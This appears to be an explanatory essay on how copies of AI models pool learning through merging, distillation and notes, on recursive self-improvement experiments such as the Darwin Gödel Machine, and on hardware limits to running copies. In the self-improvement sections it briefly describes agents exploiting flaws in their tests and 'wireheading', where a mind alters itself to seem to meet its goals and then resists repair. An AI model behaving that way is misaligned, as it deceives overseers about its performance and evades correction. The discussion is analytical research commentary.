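Copies that start from the same weights usually keep their units lined up. Suppose two copies of network A train a little further on different data. One changes the input weight of its first unit from 1 to 1.2, and the other changes the input weight of its second unit from −1 to −0.8. The first unit still handles positive numbers in both copies. Averaging gives input weights of 1.1 and −0.9, so the merged network has half of each change. Task arithmetic with λ set to 1 gives 1.2 and −0.8, so the merged network has both changes in full. When the changes are small, a network's output changes almost in proportion to them, so averaging the copies' weights gives nearly the same result as averaging their outputs. After long separate training, the copies' weights can differ too much for this to work. Even copies with similar weights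 can have changed the same weight in opposite directions, as when one has learned British spelling and the other American.

Merging is less reliable in practice than the toy example suggests. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six merging methods on four open-weight language models, with twelve separately tuned versions of each, and scored the results on sixteen benchmarks. The versions had been trained for a mix of aims that may have overlapped or conflicted. Only task arithmetic, the oldest and simplest method, reliably improved on the original model. The K2-Horizon team's merge went better, but that team had trained all five specialists itself and then retrained the merged model. A billion copies doing whatever work their customers gave them would be more like the versions in the 2025 study.

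Repeated merging also dilutes older lessons. One standard method, which *Towards Adaptive Continual Model Merging via Manifold-Aware Expert Evolution* (2026) uses as a baseline, keeps a running average and updates it with each new model. If every merge gives the old average and the new model equal weight, the first model's share halves each time and falls below a thousandth after ten merges. Giving each new model a smaller share prevents this but weakens the effect of each new lesson.

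Bostrom doubts that the first emulations could swap memories, but this doubt may matter less for two copies of the same emulation. The copies would start with the same wiring, so someone might be able to average small changes between them, but nobody has an emulation to test this on.

### Distillation

Distillation trains one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. It works even when the two have quite different weights. A language model gives every possible next token a probability. After "The capital of Australia is", a teacher might give Canberra 90 per cent and Sydney 6 per cent. The training program compares these numbers with the student's and adjusts the student's weights to reduce the difference. A common measure of the difference is

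D = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

where p(x) is the teacher's probability for token x and q(x) is the student's. The program does this at each position in a large number of answers. To pool what several specialists know, a developer has each of them teach the same student, and then copies the student.

The teacher and student don't need the same architecture or starting point. They need the same set of tokens to compare probabilities directly, but a student can also train on the teacher's text alone, which is how a firm can distil a rival's model without access to its weights. In both cases, the student may pick up traits the developer didn't mean to pass on. Distillation is the machine version of human imitation, which Hinton calls slow. It is faster between machines because many copies of the teacher can answer questions at once, and each answer can include the probabilities of all the words the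 teacher did not choose.

*Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) explains that ordinary distillation needs a stronger teacher for the student to improve. In self-distillation, one model is both teacher and student. The teacher has extra information in its context, such as a new fact or a worked example, and the student is trained to give the same answers without it. This moves the information from one copy's context into weights that every copy can use.

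### Notes and skill files

The fourth method does not change the weights. One copy writes down what it has learned, for example in a note about a customer or a skill file (instructions for a kind of task), and another copy reads the text into its context before starting work. The writer and reader need only a common language, so the method works between different companies' models and between models and people. It takes effect as soon as the second copy has read the text, but it is the slow channel in Hinton's comparison because what was learned has to be conveyed in sentences.

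*Learning on the Job* (2026) measured how much such memory helps an agent, a model that carries out tasks with tools, when its weights stay fixed. An agent built on the model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 per cent of single attempts without memory, 10.3 per cent with lessons from its own experience, and about 17 per cent with instruction. Of 84 tasks that the agent had not managed without memory, it solved 22 with instruction and 5 with experience. But it kept 88 per cent of the solutions it had gained from experience and only 65 per cent of those from instruction, though the size of this gap is very uncertain.

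### What a trillion bits can teach

Bostrom cites an estimate that an adult brain stores about a billion bits. Hinton's copies send about a thousand times as many in one exchange. Most of those bits cannot be new knowledge, because a copy doesn't learn a thousand lifetimes' worth of knowledge from a single exchange.

A gradient contains far less new information than its size suggests. As a rough calculation, suppose a copy studies a batch of a million tokens. If the model has a vocabulary of about 130,000 tokens, each token carries at most 17 bits, so the batch contains at most 17 million bits. The gradient that the copy computes from it is 16 trillion bits long, nearly a million times more, but all its information comes from the batch and the current weights. The other copies have the same weights, so they could compute the same gradient if the first copy sent them the batch, which would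 take about two milliseconds over a 10 Gbit/s link.

When copies of a network exchange gradients, each copy learns from text that the others have studied, without having to study it itself. A person can copy a textbook in seconds but still needs months to learn from it, whereas a thousand copies of a network can study a thousand batches in the time one copy takes to study one, and every copy ends up with the result. This big advantage depends on the number of copies, not on the number of bits they send. A thousand copies may still learn less than a thousand times as fast, because their batches produce one averaged step, while a copy that studied the batches in turn would take a thousand steps, each starting from weights improved by the last. If the batches are alike, the average is close to what one copy would have computed from a single batch.

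Networks also need more experience than people do. In a StarTalk podcast episode, also transcribed by The Singju Post, Hinton said a brain has about 100 trillion connections and 2 billion seconds of life, while a language model has about a trillion connections and thousands of times more experience. He said the brain has to get as much as it can from each experience, while the network has to fit a huge amount of experience into few connections. Part of what copies gain by pooling therefore makes up for how little a network learns from each example, whereas a new employee can remember a client's preference after hearing it once.

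### New lessons can overwrite old ones

Copies that average their gradients at the same step don't overwrite one another's learning, because each step takes all their data into account. But later training on new material can damage old abilities, because each piece of knowledge depends on many weights that other knowledge also depends on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Continual learning is the attempt to keep adding knowledge or skills without it.

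O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* using twenty simple invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained the facts one at a time into Qwen3-4B, an open-weight model with about 4 billion weights. Each fact went into a small adapter, which they merged into the weights before training the next. They then asked questions that the model had not seen in training. Some tested whether the model could recall the fact, and others whether it could use it, for example to work out whether a Zorvathine container could hold liquid nitrogen.

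How well the model retained facts depended heavily on how they were taught. When training repeated the same statement in two formats, the model answered 1 per cent of questions about the first nineteen facts correctly after learning the twentieth. When training used 24 varied examples per fact, including rewordings, questions and consequences, it answered 46 per cent correctly. Self-distillation did worse than direct training on the varied examples, reaching 13 per cent when the student trained on the teacher's answers and 27 to 31 per cent when it trained on its own. Putting a new fact in a note that the copy could read was much more reliable than training it into the weights. The original model answered 91 per cent correctly with the fact in its prompt, though that figure comes from more generous marking.

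O'Neill and his colleagues next tested whether a fact's survival depended on how they taught it or on how they taught later facts. They trained each of 24 facts into a separate model, then trained ten more facts into each model. When they taught the later facts by plain repetition, the models answered 8 to 9 per cent of questions about the original fact, compared with 44 to 48 per cent when they used varied examples. How they had taught the original fact made no clear difference. In a shared model, then, whether one copy's lesson survives may depend mainly on how carefully the developer prepares later lessons.

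Forgotten facts left traces in the weights that the model could no longer use to answer questions. After the repeated-statement training, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases. In those cases, a median of 69 per cent of the original gain in the statement's probability remained.

These results come from small models and only twenty facts. Larger models may have the same problem, since *CLaaS* (2026) cites earlier work in which forgetting got worse as language models grew. The problem also occurs with larger batches of facts. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) wrote four sets of 500 facts into a model in sequence, using a method that leaves the model's published file unchanged. After the fourth set, the model kept 31 per cent of its recall of the first. Copies that synchronised every hour by training new lessons into their weights would go through 24 such rounds a day.

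A developer can reduce forgetting by rehearsal, which mixes old examples in with the new ones. CLaaS, a system that updates a model from feedback it gets in use, stores past experiences and trains on them again. Rehearsal takes extra computing, and the store of old examples grows as the copies learn more. Forgetting may not be the only long-term problem. *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2026) analyses how training on one token changes a model's other predictions. According to the paper, some updates conflict directly with old knowledge, others erode it gradually, and over a longer period updates can also make the network less able to learn from later data.

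Researchers disagree about whether self-distillation solves the problem. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) use the same model as teacher and student, but give only the teacher a worked demonstration in its context. The student trains on its own answers, which tends to keep the changes close to what it already does. They report that this method learns new tasks and preserves old abilities better than ordinary training on demonstrations, and that one model can learn several skills in sequence without getting worse at earlier ones.

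A related method, SDPO, gives the teacher feedback such as error messages. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports that SDPO balances learning and forgetting better than GRPO, an established reinforcement learning method in which a model learns from scores on its own answers. But when Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models on a succession of tasks in *Denser ≠ Better*, the models trained with SDPO forgot more than those trained with GRPO, and sometimes collapsed. They trace the failures to a loop in which the student copies the teacher's small faults and then, once updated, serves as the next teacher. Both findings can be right, because the favourable result comes from training on one set of coding problems and then checking other abilities. Copies that keep pooling what they learn at work are closer to models trained on a long succession of tasks.

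### Copies at work do not train

Most language models don't change their weights in use, so the exchange that Hinton describes stops before customers get their copies. If a million copies then spend a day on different jobs, they exchange no gradients. A copy that spends an afternoon learning how one company keeps its accounts loses that knowledge when the conversation ends, unless it writes notes. Patel imagines copies merging what they learn across a whole firm, but they would need a way to retain what they learn in use, which today's models mostly lack.

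Developers can record how a model is used and train on those records later, as the company behind the coding assistant Cursor does with feedback from its users. Someone has to decide which records to learn from. A customer may approve a wrong answer, and a lesson from one firm's confidential files may be useless or illegal to share with another. Leaving the choice to a model is also risky. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which studies a small model that learns from its users, cites earlier findings that models acting as judges have systematic biases and that training on a model's own outputs can degrade it over generations. The developer then has to train the new weights, test whether the model has lost any abilities, and replace the weights that the running copies use.

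## The view that self-modification makes improvement faster and faster

If a digital mind chose its own lessons, trained new weights for itself and tested the result, each improvement might make it better at these tasks and so help it find the next improvement. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. People who hold this view expect each step to take less time than the one before.

### Good's argument and its later versions

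The statistician I. J. Good set out the argument in 1965. He imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one, which could then design an even better one. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) restated this as three premises: AI at least as intelligent as an average person will exist "before long" (within centuries), AI more intelligent than any person will come "soon after" (within decades), and AI far beyond that level will follow. He added the condition "absent defeaters" to cover disasters, a lack of motivation to build such machines, and deliberate prevention.

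Chalmers distinguishes the growth of intelligence from a "speed explosion", in which the machines only get faster. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave a short version of the speed argument in 1996. Suppose computing speed doubles after every two years of work, as the designers experience time. Once AIs design the computers they run on, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second takes one, and the third takes six months. The series 2 + 1 + ½ + ... adds up to four years, so the formula gives infinitely many doublings in that time. Chalmers notes that physics would prevent this, but he thinks human thought is probably nowhere near the physical limit. Yudkowsky later marked his article obsolete and stopped relying on hardware trends.

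His later argument, as Sotala summarises it, is that a digital mind could change its own core, the part that makes the improvements. People have invented tools and institutions that helped them invent more, but the core of the human brain has stayed the same. Sotala's example is an AI that gets better at recognising patterns and so notices inefficiencies in its own code. Fixing them frees up processing time, which it can use to look for more. He expected the largest effect from improving whatever part of the mind designs its other parts.

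Good's reasoning leads to a series of better machines, but it doesn't establish how much better each one is. Suppose the first machine designs a successor that is 10 per cent more intelligent, and each later percentage gain is half the previous one. Every machine is then more intelligent than its designer, but none is more than about 21 per cent more intelligent than the first. Improvement speeds up only if the machines' ability grows faster than the difficulty of the next step.

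There may be plenty of room for improvement before that difficulty becomes overwhelming. Sotala cites a standard production-planning problem on which computers became 43 million times faster between 1988 and 2003. Better hardware contributed a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms a factor of about 43,000.

### What a system can change, and how long each change takes

A system built on a language model can modify itself at four levels.

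| What changes | Typical time |
|---|---|
| Instructions and notes that the model reads | Seconds or minutes |
| The surrounding code, which runs the model's tools and organises its work | Hours, including tests |
| The weights, through further training | Half a day for a small adapter, about two weeks for the K2-Horizon merge and its training |
| The training of a successor from scratch | Several months for the most powerful models |

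The quickest changes can happen within a single job. The survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes *Live-SWE-Agent*, which rewrites its own tools while working on a software problem. Such changes can have large effects. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) cites an analysis of improvements to prompts, surrounding code and fine-tuning, which found that one such improvement often let a model beat another with five times as much training compute on particular kinds of task.

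The underlying model still limits what better instructions and tools can achieve. Anyone who argues that acceleration will continue therefore has to include the slower levels, or explain how the quick changes could keep producing gains without them.

### Save, alter, test and keep

With a backup added, Sotala's method of trying out changes on copies has six steps:

1. Save the current version.
2. Make as many copies as the hardware allows.
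3. Alter each copy in a different way.
4. Test all the copies on the same tasks.
5. Keep the best one as the new current version.
6. If every copy is worse than the saved version, restore that version and try other changes.

A harmful change wastes only the time and computing used to test it, but the results depend on how good the tests are. Suppose that 80 copies are equally good, and that each has an even chance of solving each of 60 tasks. The average copy solves 30, but the luckiest will usually solve about 39, or 65 per cent. Anyone who keeps that copy will think they have found an improvement. Retesting it on fresh tasks would expose the mistake, but would take more time and computing.

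A copy might also score well by exploiting a flaw in the test. The danger is greater if the system can change its goals or the test. Sotala describes "wireheading", in which a mind alters itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. It may then no longer want to repair itself.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to coding agents, programs in which a language model reads, writes and runs code. Its name comes from the Gödel machine, a theoretical program by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber that rewrites itself only after proving that the change will help. Such proofs are impossible in practice for coding agents, because even an extra tool for running tests may help one model and confuse another. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the proof with a benchmark.

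The system begins with one simple agent with a command line and a file editor. In each round, it picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent studies the logs of its own test runs, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the resulting child on 10 tasks. It tests children that can still edit code on 50 more, and the strongest of those on a further 140. The archive keeps every child that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

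After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of its tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of repairs to Python software, compared with 20 per cent for the first agent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents had learned to view selected lines of a file instead of the whole file, make several attempts at a problem, and have a model choose the best one.

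The SWE-bench run took about two weeks and produced roughly one new agent every four hours. *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), which repeated the method with newer models, puts the cost of a full run at about $13,000 on SWE-bench and $1,500 on Polyglot. Most of the money goes on testing. One pass through 60 SWE-bench tasks costs about $370 with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Zhang and colleagues also ran a version in which the original agent wrote all the changes but didn't use them itself. Scores in that version rose at first but soon levelled off, while the self-editing version kept improving. This supports the central claim of the recursive argument on a small scale, since agents with better tools were also better at modifying agents. The experiment doesn't show that improvement sped up, and scores that cannot exceed 100 per cent would be a poor measure of lasting acceleration.

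Another comparison showed the value of backups. When the researchers kept only the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. The full archive did better, partly because it kept versions that looked like failures. Two of the final winner's ancestors, at rounds 4 and 56, scored lower than their parents. If the system had strictly followed step 6 and restored the better version each time, it would have deleted them.

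Testing on too few tasks exaggerated the gains. The score rose by 24 points, from 14 to 38 per cent, on the 50 Polyglot tasks that the system used to choose agents, but by only 16.5 points on the full benchmark. Chance may explain part of the difference, and some of the changes may have suited those 50 tasks in particular.

However, most of the improvement carried over to other models. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the original model with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent's code scored 19 per cent on SWE-bench and the best agent's scored 59.5 per cent. With OpenAI's o3-mini, the scores were 23 and 33 per cent. Such a system could therefore keep its improved code when a developer supplies a better model.

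The agents changed only their tools and ways of working. The model's weights, the tests, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping children stayed fixed throughout the run. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future version might rewrite its own training program, but they did not try this because training a large model takes so much computing.

### AlphaEvolve and the successors of 2026

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, uses a similar procedure to improve programs other than itself. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes the steps. A programmer provides instructions, a starting program and an evaluator, which is code that scores other programs. A language model writes altered versions, the evaluator scores them, and only the best of the correct ones join the pool of programs to be altered further. Many processors can generate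 the alterations at once, as *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains.

*Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling, circuit design and routines for multiplying matrices among AlphaEvolve's uses. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying matrices, so faster routines could help Google train a better model for AlphaEvolve. That loop is much slower than the Darwin Gödel Machine's, because it includes a full training run. People also choose the problem and usually supply the evaluator.

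*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) lists several later systems with higher scores, but the scores are hard to compare. SICA, a self-editing agent from 2025, went from 17 to 53 per cent on a random subset of SWE-bench. The Huxley-Gödel Machine reached 56.7 per cent on a 60-task set, and a 2026 system by Liu and colleagues reached 78.3 per cent on a 60-task set and 93.3 per cent on Polyglot. Liu's group used a newer model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which may account for much of the difference.

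Sixty tasks is also a very small sample. A score of 78.3 per cent means 47 tasks out of 60, and chance alone could easily move it by five points. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026) used 60-task subsets of two other benchmarks to keep costs down, so the cost of testing still limits how reliably these systems can distinguish real improvements from chance.

Researchers have begun to let systems change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed. *Hyperagents* (2026) points out that most self-improving systems produce changes using a higher-level program that people write and the system cannot edit. It combines that program with the agent that does the tasks, so the system can rewrite both. The combined system does not depend on the Darwin Gödel Machine's assumption that an agent which is good at the test tasks will also be good at improving itself. That assumption is reasonable for coding, since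 self-modification is a coding task, but an agent could get much better at writing poetry without getting any better at editing its own program.

The Huxley-Gödel Machine deals with the same problem by judging an agent on its whole line of descendants, so an agent with a mediocre score may still be worth copying if its descendants do well. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (2026) changes the evaluators along with the agents. One run on writing research papers produced a writer, a reviewer and a second, adversarial reviewer. Changing the evaluators can keep a test from becoming too easy as the agents improve, but the test may gradually stop measuring what people care about. The researchers therefore also scored their agents on separate evaluations that the search had not used.

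### When each step gets shorter

Eth and Davidson worked out how fast improvement would have to be for the process to accelerate. They supposed that AI had taken over all AI research and that hardware stayed the same, so only software could improve. In their example, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. After two months, the same hardware can run two systems.

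If the second doubling needs six papers, the two systems take three months to write them. If the third needs 18, four systems take four and a half months, so progress slows down even though the workforce has doubled. But if the second doubling needs only three papers, the two systems finish in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps rising by 50 per cent each time, every later doubling takes three quarters as long as the one before. Progress speeds up when each doubling needs less than twice as much research as the last, and slows down when it needs more.

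Eth and Davidson measure this with a number r, the returns to research. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total amount of research done so far doubles. For efficiency to double once, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r), so each doubling also needs 2^(1/r) times as much new research as the last. Twice as many researchers are now doing the work, so it takes

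2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

times as long. With r = 2, each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the last. With r = 0.5, it takes twice as long. The table assumes that the first doubling takes 30 days.

| Doubling | r = 2 | r = 1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 30 days | 30 days | 30 days |
| Second | 21 days | 30 days | 60 days |
| Third | 15 days | 30 days | 120 days |
| Fourth | 11 days | 30 days | 240 days |
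| Fifth | 7.5 days | 30 days | 480 days |

If r stayed at 2, software efficiency would double an infinite number of times within about 102 days. In practice, r would have to fall as software neared the limit of what the hardware can do. Eth and Davidson see no reason why that limit should lie just above the first AI systems that can do all AI research. Even with r at 0.5, software would become eight times as efficient in the first seven months, although the next doubling would take another eight months.

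Researchers can estimate r from past data by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates, most of them from Epoch AI.

| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Learning from fewer examples in reinforcement learning | 1.6 |
| Solving logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

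The estimate in this list most relevant to AI is the one for image recognition, but its range is 0.8 to 2.4. Eth and Davidson also allowed for gains that efficiency figures don't include, such as new abilities, and arrived at a range of 1 to 4. These estimates all come from periods when researchers had more computing power every year.

### The objection that experiments need hardware

AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a million automated researchers with a fixed number of processors might spend most of their time waiting for results. Past improvements may have come as much from extra computing power as from extra researchers. As computing power grew, researchers also had new easy discoveries to make, because some algorithms are useful only at scales that nobody could try before.

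Eth and Davidson have several replies. Better algorithms reduce the computing each experiment needs, so the same processors can run more of them. Researchers can often use small models to predict how a large one will behave, as OpenAI did for GPT-4 with models trained on less than a thousandth of its compute. Automated researchers could check experiments more carefully for errors before running them and stop them as soon as the answer was clear. They could also concentrate on improving a model's instructions and the code around it, which need little computing to test.

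Eth and Davidson nevertheless lowered their estimate of r to between 0.5 and 2. These values are the outer columns of the first table, so the estimate allows both for doublings that keep getting shorter and for doublings that each take twice as long as the last. They still think an explosion is "at least decently likely" if hardware stays fixed and people don't prevent it. In a later paper, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Thomas Houlden gave a probability of about 60 per cent that an explosion would fit more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about 20 per cent that it would fit more than ten years of progress into that time. These probabilities are judgements, and they depend on the same uncertain returns.

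Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of computing, using changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, call the results inconclusive.

Cunningham and colleagues also show how better algorithms could stop helping altogether. In an extreme case, a model's capability is

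C = min(A, T) × T

where A is algorithmic efficiency and T is training compute. If T is 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100, but raising A to 1,000 adds nothing more until the developer gets more computing. They cite evidence that past algorithmic progress has indeed favoured large training runs, though not to this extreme.

Training time is another obstacle. If every successor needs three months of training, a new generation cannot appear every week, however good its designers are. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training runs. A 30-fold gain could make training three times as fast and leave a tenfold gain for improving the model. This works only if the other steps, including testing, get shorter too.

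### Measurements from 2026

AI companies have published figures on how much their models help with research, but most are self-reported and many measure activity instead of progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a move from chatbots that wrote short snippets to agents that write whole files. According to Cunningham and colleagues, it also says that each Anthropic engineer merged roughly eight times as many lines of code per day by the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Its comparison of research decisions is more relevant to the argument. In April 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the company's 2025 models.

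OpenAI's researchers have taken up coding agents quickly. The company reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. An OpenAI chart reproduced by Willison (2026) shows the median researcher's daily spending on AI rising from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August. Willison guesses that the steepest rise began when staff got access to GPT-6 Astra, the company's newest flagship model. This spending suggests that researchers find the agents useful, but it is an input to research, like hiring more staff.

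In an outside test, AI models helped much less with the harder part of the work. In the NanoGPT speedrun, programmers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 successive improvements made training 33 times faster. METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, estimated that each 1 per cent gain had taken about 16 hours of human work, much of it on ideas that failed. It then gave six AI models up to $10,000 each to improve on a version from March 2026, and the models made only small contributions.

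*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to orchard robots that pick the low-hanging fruit. On this account, an early burst of automated discoveries is weak evidence of how long the discoveries will continue. The speedrun agents started after people had made 78 record-breaking improvements, so few easy ones were left.

Cunningham and colleagues used available figures to estimate whether AI research is already accelerating itself. They measured ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. They assumed that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which makes r equal to 1. Each doubling of efficiency then needs twice as much research as the last. In their data, a doubling adds about 4.5 points to the index, so a 4.5-point gain must double research effort for progress to keep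 its pace. This is roughly 15 per cent more research for each point.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. Anthropic's staff said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent a point, compounded. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by nearly 50 per cent, but effort would have to rise by 100 per cent for the next doubling to take no longer than the last. If the companies stopped adding people and computing, each doubling would take about a third longer than the one before.

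This conclusion is sensitive to both numbers. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year when every kind of software progress is included. If research effort still only triples, r becomes about 2.1 and the next doubling needs about 1.4 times as much research as the last. A rise of nearly 50 per cent would then be just enough for acceleration.

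However, the fourfold productivity figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge. METR's survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of between 1.4 and 2 times. With a twofold gain over the 16 points, doubling efficiency would raise research effort by only about 22 per cent, too little for acceleration under either value of r. Whether self-improvement has passed the threshold therefore depends on quantities that nobody outside the companies can measure well. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, similarly argues that the historical estimates of r rest on weak data and badly specified models.

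Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points may therefore understate the effect of the latest point. In a note for METR (2026), two of them call the calculation "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

They also consider an acceleration limited to work that computers can check automatically. The save-alter-test procedure suits speeding up code and writing proofs that a program can verify, but it may take years to learn whether a research question was a good choice. If AI improves only one part of training, another part can become a weak link, as in Jones and Tonetti's model, and progress stalls after a fast start. A routine that already uses half of a processor's capacity can become at most twice as fast, no matter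 how many copies work on it.

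## The view that hardware limits the number of copies

A model's file costs little to store, but a copy does no work until it runs on a processor, where it uses memory and power for as long as it runs. Sotala noted that the size of a population of digital minds depends mainly on hardware, whereas the size of a human population depends mainly on resources such as food and medicine. People who stress this limit accept that copying is quick and cheap, but argue that estimates of how large a copied workforce could be, or how fast it could grow, should be based on the number of chips available to run it.

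### What a running copy uses

To produce one token, a model multiplies its weights by the numbers passing through the network and adds up the results. Each weight in use requires one multiplication and one addition, so a model using N weights needs about 2N operations per token. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token. Kimi K2.6, the example in Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), has 1 trillion weights but uses 32 billion per token, which takes about 64 billion operations.

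The processors must also fetch the weights from memory before multiplying them. Epoch AI considers a rack of 72 linked Nvidia GB200 processors. K2.6's weights fill 500 GB at four bits each, and the rack reads its memory at 576 TB a second, so one pass through all the weights takes about 0.87 milliseconds. In that pass, the rack can produce the next token for every copy it is running. Reading each copy's context of about 8,500 tokens adds 0.0005 milliseconds. Producing one token for each copy therefore takes about 0.92 milliseconds with 100 copies and about 1.27 with 800, so the rack produces eight times as many tokens in 38 per cent more time.

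A rack that ran one copy at a time would leave most of its arithmetic capacity idle. Running more copies at once raises total output until arithmetic takes longer than reading memory. Epoch's basic calculation puts that point at about 870 copies per rack for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output, and at about 130 for requests with 25,000 tokens of input. Beyond that point, each extra copy slows down the others.

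### How many copies the training hardware can run

Once training ends, the developer can use the same hardware to run the model. Training takes about 6N operations per token: 2N to make a prediction, as in ordinary use, and about 4N more to work out how each weight should change. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6ND operations. A cluster that finishes in T seconds performs 6ND/T operations a second. If its processors stay equally busy when they run the model, at 2N operations per token, the cluster can produce

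tokens per second = (6ND/T) / 2N = 3D/T

The size of the model cancels out, because a larger model needs a larger cluster to train in the same time. Suppose D is 15 trillion tokens, about as many as the largest K2-Horizon model processed in its first training stage, and training takes 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. The cluster can then produce 5.8 million tokens a second, enough to run 580,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. Training on twice as much text in the same time would double the number of copies, because it would require a cluster twice as large.

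*Counting AGIs* estimates that thousands to tens of thousands of human researchers have driven recent progress in AI, and predicts that a similar number of human-level AI workers would speed up that progress substantially. If the calculation above were right, the first developer to train such a worker could run several times that many as soon as training ended, though they would need processors that the developer also uses for experiments.

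### Why real systems run fewer copies

The formula treats every token as output, but a working copy reads far more than it writes. With eight tokens of input for each token of output, one in nine tokens processed is output, and the number of copies falls from 580,000 to 64,000. With 25 tokens of input for each token of output, it falls to about 22,000.

Epoch's figures for the GB200 rack show further losses. The rack is rated at 720 quadrillion four-bit operations a second, which at 64 billion per token would give about 11 million tokens a second. Allowing for eight input tokens per output token reduces this to 1.25 million output tokens. Including attention, the calculation that relates each token to the earlier context, lowers Epoch's theoretical estimate to about 640,000. Epoch then adjusted the estimate to fit 111 measured runs of a closely related model, which lowered it to 400,000,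 because processors seldom reach their rated speed and lose time exchanging data. This is less than 4 per cent of the 11 million calculated from the rated speed alone.

Long contexts reduce the number of copies much more. The following table gives Epoch's estimates for all 3.4 million GB200 and GB300 processors that existed at the end of 2025, which made up roughly 40 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. The last column is the output divided by 35 tokens a second, about the slowest speed Epoch thinks users will accept.

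| Input and output per request | Output tokens per second | Copies at 35 tokens a second |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 and 1,000 | 20 billion | 570 million |
| 25,000 and 1,000 | 6 billion | 170 million |
| 128,000 and 1,000 | 500 million | 14 million |

These estimates assume that the model processes all of its input from scratch for each request. Software that saves an agent's processed context, as LMSYS's does, can skip most of that computation when the agent resends the same text. The amount of memory then limits how many copies can run.

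LMSYS measured this with Kimi K3. In its best arrangement, K3 reached 2,808 tokens a second per processor, a total that may include input tokens. When LMSYS replayed real coding-agent sessions with contexts of around 100,000 tokens, eight GB300 processors produced 541 tokens a second across 48 sessions, or about 68 per processor and 11 per session.

Better software can also let the same chips run more copies. In an earlier layout, each of the eight processors stored the full context for part of the model, and output collapsed at 16 sessions. LMSYS instead divided the context among the processors, which raised their total capacity from 1.5 million tokens to 12.2 million and let them serve all 48 sessions.

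### How many workers the tokens are worth

The number of copies doesn't show how many people they could replace, because a token is not a unit of work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* converts tokens into work for GPT-5. It estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 Nvidia H100 processors for running models, and that GPT-5 needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token. From these figures and the number of messages ChatGPT sends, it arrives at an estimate of about 19 trillion tokens a day.

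Epoch then compared these tokens with human work in two ways. People think at about 380 words a minute, or 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, which would make GPT-5's output equal to the thinking of 80 million people. But on software tasks that METR had timed, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. By that measure, the same output equals the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Epoch combined the two methods and got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. The estimate covers only tasks that GPT-5 could do, and Epoch warns that it does not mean OpenAI could replace 7 million employees.

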